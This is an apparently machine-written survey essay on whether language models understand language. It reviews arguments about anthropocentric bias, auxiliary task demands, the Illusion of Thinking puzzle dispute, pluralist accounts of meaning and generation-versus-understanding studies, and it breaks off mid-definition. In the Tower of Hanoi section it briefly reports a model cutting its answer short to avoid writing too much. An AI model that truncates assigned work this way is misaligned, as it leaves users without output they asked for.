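For a model that learned only from text, the argument shows that form alone can't determine what words refer to. Concluding that the model understands nothing also requires assuming that all understanding depends on a link to things or intentions outside language, which Bender and Koller built into their definition. That assumption is plausible for "apple" but much less so for "and", because understanding "and" seems to be mostly a matter of following the rules of inference.

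Hattiangadi and Schoubye resist even this, arguing that the rules for "and" also describe an electrical circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on, so following them doesn't make a system's "and" a word about truth. Yet a teacher would not normally ask for anything more from a student who drew every inference with "and" correctly. Differences like the one between "apple" and "and" are part of why Søgaard and others distinguish kinds of understanding.

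## The case that denying understanding is an anthropocentric error

A teacher who accepts a student's correct inferences as proof that she understands "and", but requires further proof from a machine, needs a reason for treating them differently. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often apply this kind of double standard to language models without giving a reason. They write about cognitive competence in general, so their argument applies most directly to ability-based accounts of understanding, where it is hard to tell whether a system that fails a test lacks the ability.

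The cheating student and the panicking student show that someone can pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that competence. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models mostly allow for only the first. When a model passes a test, these researchers ask whether it really has the competence, but when it fails, they conclude that it doesn't. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this habit comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. They give examples of the habit but don't count studies, so it is hard to tell how common it is.

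The asymmetry isn't always a bias. If systems with a competence nearly always pass a test for it, and systems without it sometimes pass too, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. An incoherent text can be more informative than a coherent one for the same reason. But a failure is much weaker evidence if competent systems often fail for unrelated reasons. Millière and Rathkopf call the tendency to overlook this possibility *auxiliary oversight*. A competent model can fail because experimenters give it less help than they give people, or because a step that is trivial for people is hard for the model.

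### Tests that ask for something extra

Developmental psychologists have long had the problem that a test can miss what children know because it demands other skills. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when somebody names it, well before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss their knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same problem in tests of language models. In one experiment, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and tested each model in two ways. The direct test checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The other test showed the model both sentences and asked for the number of the more grammatical one. They presented each pair in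 both orders, so a model that always chose "1" would score 50%.

Models did worse when they had to answer the question, and the gap was largest in models that were smaller or had less training. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when models predicted the last word of a passage and when they solved two kinds of reasoning problem. In the reasoning problems, the extra demand was to write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. One problem asks for the price of a coat, given that a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the right answer and 0.1 to the tempting one, and spreads the rest over other continuations. It would choose correctly between those two answers, but when it has to write an answer, it would be right only one time in five.

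Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that judging sentences is a separate task from tracking grammar. This is convincing, because people can speak grammatically all their lives without ever comparing two sentences. But a model that assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, yet can't say which of two sentences is better, has failed to follow a simple question in English. The experiment therefore supports the model's formal linguistic competence but leaves its functional competence in doubt. The models tested date from early 2024 or before, and Hu and Frank's finding suggests that the gap between the two tasks should be small in today's much larger models.

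A test can also be harder for models than for the people they are compared with. Millière and Rathkopf describe a 2022 study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues on nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man whom the sisters know holds are rusty", in which the last two verbs each have to agree with a noun several words back. People did better than the models. Andrew Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. This comparison was fairer because the people had practised too, even if the examples taught the models the construction instead of showing that they could already handle it.

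The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, repeats this warning about uneven comparisons and adds another case. A model that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer a test about other people's beliefs in the required format, but still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to a wrong one.

The dispute over letter-string analogies is less clear-cut. In these puzzles, if [A B C] becomes [A B E], then [M N O] should become [M N Q], because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf report that in 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. If it runs D, A, F, B, E, C, then [D A F] might become [D A E], and [A F B] should become [A F C]. The models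 did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which models did badly unless they could run a program. People have to count too, but they can do it easily with the list in front of them.

Millière and Rathkopf say only that the difference in counting "could explain" the gap. The extra demand is less clearly separate from the competence in this case. Someone who can move two places along the familiar alphabet but not along a new one may simply remember that E comes two places after C. Applying the relation to an unfamiliar order is arguably part of grasping the analogy.

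### Too little computation, or the wrong process

A model may also fail because it has to answer too soon. Millière and Rathkopf call this a *test-time computational bottleneck*. It limits the work a model can do on the task itself, whereas a question about grammar adds a second task. A student may likewise fail at a sum in her head but succeed on paper. Theoretical results show that models of the usual design can't solve many problems that take a sequence of steps if they have to reply at once. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, and reasoning models can do better on hard mathematics when they can write more before answering.

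Huginn-0125 shows the effect without any extra writing, because it can refine its internal state repeatedly before it outputs a word. When Millière and Rathkopf ran it on the sentence about the glow sticks and the mason jars, it first ranked the wrong answer, "jars", higher and switched to "glow sticks" only after more steps. The sentence and the model's weights stayed the same throughout. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the early mistake came from the bottleneck and that the model had the competence all along.

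One sentence with two possible answers can't establish this, because a model that drifted towards "glow sticks" for some irrelevant reason would give the same result. A better test would change "too big" to "too small", which makes "jars" the right answer, and check whether the model then shifts towards "jars" with extra steps. But the model's developers found that its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with the number of steps, which makes drift a less likely explanation.

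The third source of failure, *mechanistic interference*, lies inside the model. A network may learn both a general method for a task and a cruder one, such as recalling memorised answers, and the cruder one may sometimes determine the output, as researchers have found in small networks trained on modular addition. A critic could say that such a network's competence is just fragile. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method, so it exists even when something else suppresses it. This answer is good on a model-based account of understanding but weaker on an ability-based one, since a student who knows a rule but nearly always gives a wrong answer from memory is hardly better at the task than one who never learned the rule.

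### What would count against competence?

If all these factors can excuse a failure, it may seem that no failure could ever count against a model. Someone can always suggest that a different prompt or a little more time would have helped. Millière and Rathkopf don't state a rule for when an excuse is good enough, but their comments on the grammar experiment suggest one. They call the demand genuine because it lowers performance, and auxiliary because it is conceptually independent of the ability under test. A good excuse should therefore meet two conditions:

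1. The factor is conceptually separate from the competence.
2. Performance returns when experimenters remove the factor.

A failure with no such excuse is evidence against the competence.

Removing a factor usually means helping the model, and the help must not supply the ability being tested. Pen and paper don't supply a student's ability to do mathematics, but an answer sheet could let a student pass without it. Huginn's extra steps are like pen and paper because they add no information about jars beyond what was already in the weights and the sentence. A prompt with worked examples falls somewhere between pen and paper and an answer sheet.

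Researchers also have to specify the competence before they see the results. The published version of Millière and Rathkopf's paper defines competence by what a system can do under "fair testing conditions". They call conditions fair when no auxiliary factor impedes the mechanisms behind the competence. But an auxiliary factor is one that lies outside the competence, so the definitions of competence and fair conditions depend on each other. A defender could therefore narrow the competence after every failure until it covered only what the model gets right.

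Excusing a system's failures also weakens the evidence from its successes. Suppose that systems without the competence pass a test 30% of the time. If competent systems pass 95% of the time, a success favours the competence by about 3 to 1, but if they pass only half the time, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. If a defender excuses so many failures that competent systems would pass no more often than the others, neither a success nor a failure is evidence about the competence. A success can still be strong evidence if the excuse is a factor that makes the test harder for every system. If competent systems pass half the time but systems without the competence pass only 5% of the time, a success favours the competence by 10 to 1.

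### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started an argument whose outcome depended on these conditions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested language models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the basic rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a row and rearranging stacks of blocks.

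Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on, with similar models that answer more directly. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost nothing. Near the point of collapse the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of room left to write more. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

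Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the tests. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the original paper included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them. In the Tower of Hanoi, long solutions exceeded the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 disks roughly 82,000, while the limit for most models was 64,000. In someone else's replication, a model cut its answer short, writing that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under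 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks. The main result held because the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks. Lawsen accepts that this is well below the output limit and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have produced a correct but unfinished list.

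Length may still explain a good deal. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are. Its chances of a perfect solution are

0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73 for five disks

0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08 for eight disks

0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.00003 for ten disks

The model's accuracy would collapse even though its skill at each move never changed. To test whether random token selection caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. That rules out one source of mistakes, but a model can also make them without randomness.

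The failures on River Crossing with three pairs are much harder to explain away. The puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, and a model that got 99% of moves right would solve it about 90% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong at about the fourth move, although it could write about 100 correct moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had little to learn from because the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If they are right, the models' success with the Tower of Hanoi came partly from familiarity with the puzzle. The three-pair result is the paper's best evidence that the models' ability was narrower than their fluent reasoning suggested, and none of Lawsen's objections undermines it.

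The finding about algorithms is weaker than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi prompt included the standard recursive method, but the checkers prompt included a procedure that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following that procedure still has to search for the solution, so failing the checkers puzzle doesn't show that it can't carry out prescribed steps.

Lawsen asks the model for a program instead of a long list of moves, but this may remove the need to work anything out. Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory. The two sides also mean different things by competence. Lawsen means knowing how to solve the puzzle, which is separate from typing out thousands of moves, while Shojaee and colleagues include carrying out a long series of steps reliably. Lawsen's choice seems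 closer to what most people mean by understanding, since a person can understand the Tower of Hanoi and still lose track at move 40. A fairer test would ask for a program that solves a puzzle nobody has published. The results on both sides describe only models from the first half of 2025.

### Right answers by unfamiliar methods

Critics can discount a model's successes on the grounds that it doesn't reach its answers as people do. Millière and Rathkopf call this *mechanistic chauvinism*. In their example, a model that had memorised a table of sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't solve new ones. But a model that had learned a general method would be competent, they say, even if people use a different method.

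The charge of anthropocentrism is fair when a critic's only reason for denying understanding is that the model works differently from people, but not when the critic has grounds to expect that the difference will matter on new cases. It does matter for LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, which has no entry for 2.5 seconds. When a model's method is unfamiliar, there is good reason to test it on new problems, and its answers to those should then count for more than how strange the method is.

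Millière and Rathkopf apply the charge of anthropocentrism to linguists in Chomsky's tradition. Many of these linguists say that models lack genuine syntactic competence, however good their sentences are, because the models are statistical systems that predict words and have no internal knowledge of hierarchical rules. Millière and Rathkopf reply that there is growing evidence that models do represent hierarchical structure, even if not in the form that linguistic theory describes. They add that if competence requires one particular human architecture, models are incompetent by definition and no experiment can show otherwise.

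But these linguists mostly want to explain the human mind, so it matters to them how a model handles syntax. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) discusses an argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre that even if a model matches people on a syntactic task, it doesn't follow that people perform the task by the same computations. A linguist who says that models lack the grammar people have may therefore be right and isn't being chauvinistic, though it would be chauvinistic to conclude that models can't handle syntax.

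The charge doesn't fit Searle or Bender and Koller very well either. Millière and Rathkopf use "bias" to mean a pattern of reasoning without adequate justification, and these critics offer arguments. To show that they are biased, someone would first have to show that their arguments fail. Millière and Rathkopf set aside all facts about physical implementation, because requiring a biological brain would make the question impossible to test by experiment. This is a sensible policy for experimenters, but it doesn't refute Searle's claim that brains have causal powers that programs lack.

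### Real people as the yardstick

Critics sometimes hold models to a standard that no real person meets. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this *anthropofabulation*, which combines defining psychological terms by the human case with exaggerating how well people perform. Millière gives the example of grammar, where researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with competence, but disregard people's mistakes. A critic who took one wrong move among 255 as proof that a model doesn't understand the Tower of Hanoi would make the same error, since few people could write out all 255 moves without a slip. Ordinary conversation may also involve less reasoning than critics assume, if Gelman's description of his own conversation is typical.

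The obvious remedy is to give people the same test under the same conditions. Even then, people and models with equal scores may make different kinds of mistake. Millière accepts that the excuses psychologists make for people don't apply neatly to models. Many human mistakes have temporary causes that experimenters can control, such as distraction, and a badly designed test isn't quite the equivalent for a model. If a model makes the same mistake however experimenters word the question, the fact that tired people make just as many mistakes does little to excuse it.

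A more modest view of how much people understand also weakens the argument that coherent language shows understanding. If people often talk fluently about things they don't understand, then fluency is weaker evidence of understanding in people, and there is less reason to treat it as evidence in a machine.

Millière and Rathkopf accept human capacities as a first template because people are the only undisputed case. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's notion of an *investigative kind*, a category that guides a search without fixing what the search must find. They expect the template to change. What researchers find inside models may lead them to describe a capacity differently, and the new description may lead them to look for other mechanisms. Researchers may end up with categories that suit machines better than people.

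Chemists first recognised acids by their sour taste and now define them by how they react. The new definition includes substances that nobody would taste, but it still covers vinegar and lemon juice and helps to explain why they are sour. A revised notion of understanding should likewise fit the clear human cases and explain what makes them clear. If researchers adjusted the notion until it fitted language models but no longer fitted people, they might learn a lot about the models, but they would no longer be asking whether the models understand.

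## The view that understanding comes in several kinds

Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen notes in the university's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that someone who says "It's raining" normally knows about weather and has felt rain on her skin. She concludes that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Her example also suggests that "understanding" can mean using a word well, knowing about the thing or having experienced it. These usually go together in people, so nobody has to say which they mean, but a language model may have some and lack others. Several researchers therefore reject the demand for a single yes or no on whether models understand.

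### A new form of understanding

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer are the best-known holders of this view. Asked the title question of Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?* (2023), Krakauer answered "Yes and no". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of 480 language researchers on whether a model trained only on text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". About 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Two researchers could agree about everything such a model might do and still give opposite answers because they interpret "non-trivial" differently.

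According to Mitchell and Krakauer, human understanding relies on concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and their causes. These mental models are compact and need little data. Astronomers, for instance, moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity, and each step explained more with less. Language models instead store correlations on a scale no person could manage.

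Such correlations can mislead. In one test, the model BERT received an argument for letting felons vote that mentioned a person who stole a car at 17. It had to choose between the statements "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did nearly as well as people on problems of this kind. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they altered the problems to remove these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

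Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that if a system's correlations are so extensive that they don't break down in this way, it may no longer make sense to call them "spurious", and the system might have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes with what some people describe as an alien intuition. They expect different forms of understanding to suit different problems, with large statistical models doing best on tasks that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge and people doing best where data are scarce and causes are clear.

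This appealing picture doesn't explain why the new form counts as *understanding*. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer offer no definition of their own, and proposes that anyone assessing understanding should specify which questions, answers and explanations count. Without some such restriction, even the table of falling distances could have a new form of understanding. Krakauer himself seems wary of that conclusion. In Santa Fe Institute's *Could AI ever truly understand?* he compares language models to an abacus and warns that "we cannot confuse having this tool with having an understanding". One reasonable restriction is that a system must keep succeeding when the familiar clues are gone. BERT would fail that test. A system that passed it would have a claim to understanding on an ability-based account, however strange its methods.

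### One claim, several verdicts

Chen and colleagues turn the idea that understanding comes in several kinds into a five-step procedure that can be applied to the claim "this model understands English".

1. *Specify the system.* Let it be one trained model with fixed weights and no access to tools. If a person guides the model with careful prompts, the claim is about a different system, and some of the credit may belong to the person.
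2. *Specify the target.* "English" is too broad, so take English grammar and, separately, the meaning of "strawberry".
3. *Choose an account of understanding.* It may concern abilities or internal models, with or without a requirement about causal history or experience.
4. *Check that the evidence fits the account, and narrow the claim if it doesn't.* Suppose the evidence is a large set of coherent essays on unfamiliar topics, many of which mention strawberries, and nobody has looked inside the model.
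5. *State the verdict.*

The verdicts then come out roughly as follows.

| Account | English grammar | "Strawberry" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes, for the kinds of sentence in the essays | Yes, for the uses in the essays |
| Internal model | Unsettled, since essays are only indirect evidence | Unsettled, for the same reason |
| Ability, with the right history | Yes, because the model learned from English itself | Disputed, because it learned only from what people wrote about strawberries |
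| Ability, with experience | Probably yes, since grammar seems to involve no special feeling | No, if understanding the word requires having tasted one and the model has tasted nothing |

The essays are the same in every cell. The history requirement also gives different results for the two targets, because text is a sample of English but not of fruit. So the common complaint that a model has "only seen text" is much weaker against the claim that it understands grammar than against the claim that it understands fruit.

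The procedure doesn't determine which account is correct, and Chen and colleagues suggest choosing by purpose. People who use a model as a tool may care mostly about its abilities, scientists who want to learn from it may care about its internal model, and patients may want a therapist with the right history and perhaps the right feelings. This is a sensible guide to what to test, but a model doesn't gain or lose understanding when its use changes. Someone who thinks that only one of these accounts describes real understanding therefore has no reason to change their mind.

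### Søgaard's map of meaning

Søgaard instead distinguishes kinds of meaning. *Inferential* meaning is how expressions relate to each other, as "car" relates to "vehicle". *Referential* meaning is how expressions relate to the world, as "car" relates to cars.

Søgaard classifies positions by their answers to four yes-or-no questions. Do models have inferential meaning? Do they refer to things because of their internal structure? Do they refer because of external causes, such as where their training text came from? Do only chatbots refer, because people have given them feedback? These questions allow 16 combinations of answers. He regards yes answers to the last two as arguably incompatible, which rules out four combinations and leaves 12. He finds defenders for only five of these and adds a sixth of his own.

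Searle holds that language models have syntax but no meaning, as do Bender and Koller. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models have only inferential meaning. Søgaard's own earlier work argued that they also have reference, through their internal structure, while Cappelen and Dever base reference on links to a community of speakers, as do Mandelkern and Linzen. Patrick Butlin, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, attributes reference only to chatbots. The right-hand column below adds what each position implies about coherent text.

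| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning | What coherent text is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Command of form |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Inferential meaning |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, if that structure matches the world's | Inferential meaning and, indirectly, the matching structure |
| Links to speakers | Yes | Yes, through the people who wrote the text | Inferential meaning; reference depends on the links |
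| Chatbots only | Yes | Only with human feedback | Inferential meaning; reference depends on the feedback |
| Søgaard's sixth | Yes | Yes, through structure and external causes | Inferential meaning and part of what reference needs |

On five of the six positions, therefore, coherence counts as evidence of inferential meaning, at least when the reasoning is coherent and not just the topic. Søgaard suspects that supporters of "syntax only" mostly agree, since otherwise they would have to claim that models memorised all their inferences. He says that a model has inferential meaning if it has a world model, but he uses that term very broadly. A network of everyday concepts with recognisable relations is enough, so even WordNet, a database of relations among English words, could be a world model. Critics can accept that language models have inferential meaning in this sense without giving up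 anything they care about.

The more interesting argument concerns reference. Models trained on different languages arrange their words in similar ways, and researchers have used this similarity to extract bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. For example, suppose that in an English model, "dog" is a distance of 2 from "cat" and 6 from "car", and "cat" is 7 from "car". In a German model, word X is 6 from word Y and 2 from word Z, and Y is 7 from Z. Only one of the six ways to pair the words preserves all the distances, so X must be "dog", Z "cat" and Y "car". If two of the distances had been equal, two pairings would have worked.

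Matching "dog" to "Hund" still links words only to words. Søgaard replies that models' arrangements also resemble those of systems trained on images, and even patterns of brain activity. He calls a link to some representation of the world *weak* reference and a link to the world itself *strong* reference, and claims good evidence only for weak reference. This distinction removes much of his disagreement with Bender and Koller, who were asking about something outside all representations. How closely the arrangements match remains a factual question that experiments can answer.

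Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a pretrained model so good at dialogue that further training changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is an exact copy of the original, but on this view only the chatbot understands. He finds this absurd. But people who accept a history requirement already think that identical systems can differ in what they understand, as with the AI therapist and the two patients named Alex. His own sixth position also lets external causes fix what proper names refer to, so he has to accept that two identical models could mean different people by "James". He has a better objection to relying on links to speakers alone. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same links to the people who wrote its training text as a good model does.

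### Attributing understanding because it helps

van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, doesn't try to find out which kind of understanding is real. The argument, which first appeared in a 2023 paper with three colleagues, starts from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. To take this stance is to predict what something will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If a man runs towards a bus stop, an observer who assumes that he wants to catch the bus can predict that he will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about his neurons.

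Van Dijk thinks attributing understanding to a model can be justified when it helps people predict the model's behaviour and get things done, whether or not the model actually has those mental states. For example, saying that a chatbot "confuses the two dates" explains a mistake faster than any description of its weights, and helps the user decide what to type next. For other tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars, physics works better. Scientists may decline to attribute understanding to a model if doing so doesn't fit their other theories. Van Dijk also doesn't say that people *should* think of models this way.

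Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommends nearly the opposite. He warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to regard these systems as more human than they are, and advises people to regularly remind themselves how the systems work. On this view, a person who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text. The two pieces of advice are compatible, though. A footnote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) cites a suggestion by Shanahan and two colleagues that people can use human terms fairly safely if they treat the model as playing a role.

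The pragmatic view can also count against attributing understanding to a model. Anyone who assumed that BERT understood arguments would have expected removing a few verbal clues to make little difference. Instead, its performance collapsed, as one would expect if it was looking for words like *not*. On this view, coherent text is a reason to try the intentional stance, and the model's later behavior shows whether that stance helps predict what it does.

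But people seldom wait to find out. *LLMorphism* (2026) says they are especially prone to take the intentional stance when language is involved. Van Dijk also counts a sense of relationship or consolation among the possible benefits of attributing mental states to models. A lonely user might take comfort in believing that a chatbot understands her, even if the belief makes her predictions worse. So the proposal works as a guide to evidence only if "useful" means useful for prediction.

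### Meaning as use

Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use seems to support the claim that language models understand language, since they use words so well, but recent papers disagree about whether it does. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) recalls his point that nobody can list strict rules for how people use words. Computer scientists spent decades writing such rules, then gave up and turned to statistics, which partly proved him right. This is a good point about language, but it doesn't show that the statistical systems understand language.

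Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues from Wittgenstein that language models don't participate in language in the required sense. He adds the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. If a doctor says that a drug is safe, her patient can ask for reasons, and she has to answer for the consequences if she is wrong. When a chatbot prints the same sentence, people decide whether it is correct and bear the responsibility. Fenoglio says that better models wouldn't change this and that no behavioural evidence could, because participation depends on a system's position in a social practice, not on its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

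If Fenoglio is right, coherence is no evidence of understanding in his sense. His account is convincing about responsibility but less so about understanding, because users also challenge chatbots, which then give reasons or withdraw what they wrote. A parent corrects a toddler in a similar way, and the toddler can't be held responsible for much of what she says either. Fenoglio could reply that the toddler will grow up to hold other people to their word, but she seems to understand "hot" well before that.

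Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, takes the opposite extreme. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. On this definition, the meanings of most words lie in their relations to other words. To use "justice" correctly, a model must master its connections with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other terms. Borchmann calls it "irrelevant" whether this is human-like understanding. On his view, coherent text is close to direct proof, because mastering the relations within texts is all there is to mastering language.

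But Mańczak held that we must take the meanings of some words as self-evident, because dictionaries would be circular if every word were defined by other words. Critics will ask how anything could be self-evident to a program that has only text. Borchmann and the critics may therefore agree about whether a language model understands "justice" but disagree about whether it understands "red", which is a much smaller dispute than whether language models understand language.

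### Has the dilemma gone away?

Some ways of dividing understanding only rename the problem. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree, but assumes that "deep" understanding is human-like by definition. A critic who used to say that models don't understand can now say that they understand only shallowly, without changing any other claim. A defender who calls every success a new form of understanding can never be wrong. A division is useful when there is a way to tell whether a system has each kind.

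Separating the senses of "understanding" removes some disagreements. *The Singleton Fallacy* notes that some critics appeal to intuition without defining understanding, whereas Bender and Koller define it as recovering the speaker's intent from an expression. Someone who says models grasp relations among words hasn't contradicted Bender and Koller. Wright and Searle can likewise agree that a model has a rich map of word meanings, even though Searle denies that it is conscious.

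On this view, the argument from coherence can also be strong for one kind of understanding and very weak for another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose our credence in each kind is 0.2 before we read a long, well-reasoned text from a model. If a model with inferential meaning would write such a text 90% of the time and a model without it 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9 and our credence in inferential meaning rises to 0.69. For strong reference, a critic might put the probabilities at 90% and 80%, so the ratio is about 1.1 and the credence rises only to 0.22. If experience makes no difference to what a model writes, the ratio for experience is 1 and the credence stays at 0.2.

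Other disagreements are about facts, and remain however we define "understanding". For example, a model that gives good directions around a city may contain something like a street map, or it may only have learned which street names tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding and use research on the internal workings of models to argue that the view that they merely imitate is increasingly hard to defend. They add that the findings show this only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. But someone who rejects their theory still has to accept the findings or dispute them on empirical grounds.

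People will also keep disagreeing about which kinds should be called simply "understanding". Moore thinks that models understand parts of language, though not as people understand each other. He still considers it generally wrong to say that they "understand", because human and model understanding differ so much. He adds that using the word has consequences. A patient told that a chatbot has "a form of understanding" of her illness will probably expect from it what she expects from a doctor.

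Finally, the kinds of understanding may not be independent. Once they are distinguished, Hinton's claim that good prediction requires understanding becomes several claims. To predict the end of a detective novel reliably, a system plausibly has to track which statements follow from which, but it is implausible that it has to feel suspense. It is much harder to say whether it also needs an internal model of the house, the guests and the murder, and the answer depends on how well a system without one could predict the ending.

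## Tests of whether coherent answers and understanding go together

Researchers have asked language models to write something and then tested whether they can judge, use or explain what they wrote. This is much like a teacher questioning a student she suspects of copying an essay. If the student can't explain the essay, it is no longer good evidence that he understands the subject. The researchers treat understanding as a set of abilities and don't examine what happens inside the model.

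### Writing a summary and recognising one

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without learning to understand it equally well. Most people are the other way round, since they can follow a good novel but couldn't write one. The hypothesis compares a person and a model that are equally good at producing answers to some task *t*. If *g* is the score for producing answers and *u* is the score for understanding them, then

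*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) implies *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. A model could therefore understand a good deal and still fit the hypothesis, as long as it understands less than a person who writes equally well.

"The Generative AI Paradox" (West et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summarising and common sense. For each task, the model wrote an answer, which paid workers graded, and separately picked the right answer from a list. On ten of the sets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on seven both models did. In a summarising task, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate on the harder lists.

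In a second experiment, the models wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. They often made mistakes, and people who read the same passages did better. In a similar example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the human score for writing came from reference answers that other people had already written for the datasets. The study therefore never compared one person's writing with the same person's understanding. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that people would answer questions about their own passages almost perfectly. This assumption is plausible for a story about three friends but less so for an essay full of borrowed phrases.

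Choosing from a list is also a different task from writing, and Hu and Frank found that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model knows. But GPT-4 chose perfectly from the easy lists, so it could handle the format. It had trouble telling a good summary from a nearly good one, and that ability seems close to what most people mean by understanding the article.

Later studies found models that were better at judging answers than producing them. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) tested models on problems from elite programming competitions. One version of GPT-4o solved about 1% of them at the first attempt, but it was the best of the models tested at identifying which of its own solutions were correct. It rated a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time, though so few of its solutions were correct that this figure may be unreliable. *GENIUS*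 (2026) turned drawing tasks for image models into multiple-choice questions about what the instructions required. The models often answered these correctly but still drew the wrong picture.

So models can be better at creating than at understanding, or the reverse. This counts against the claim that coherence requires understanding, at least if understanding a text includes recognising a good summary of it. It is still compatible with the weaker claim that coherence is some evidence of understanding. West and colleagues found that scores for writing and choosing rose together across tasks more steeply in people than in GPT-4, as we would expect if good writing is evidence of understanding in both but weaker evidence in models.

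### Why a short exam works for people

A few questions are usually enough to tell whether a student understands a concept, even though an examiner could ask endless questions about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

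They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string that is a valid use of the concept and 0 to each string that isn't. One function, *f**, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings S such that

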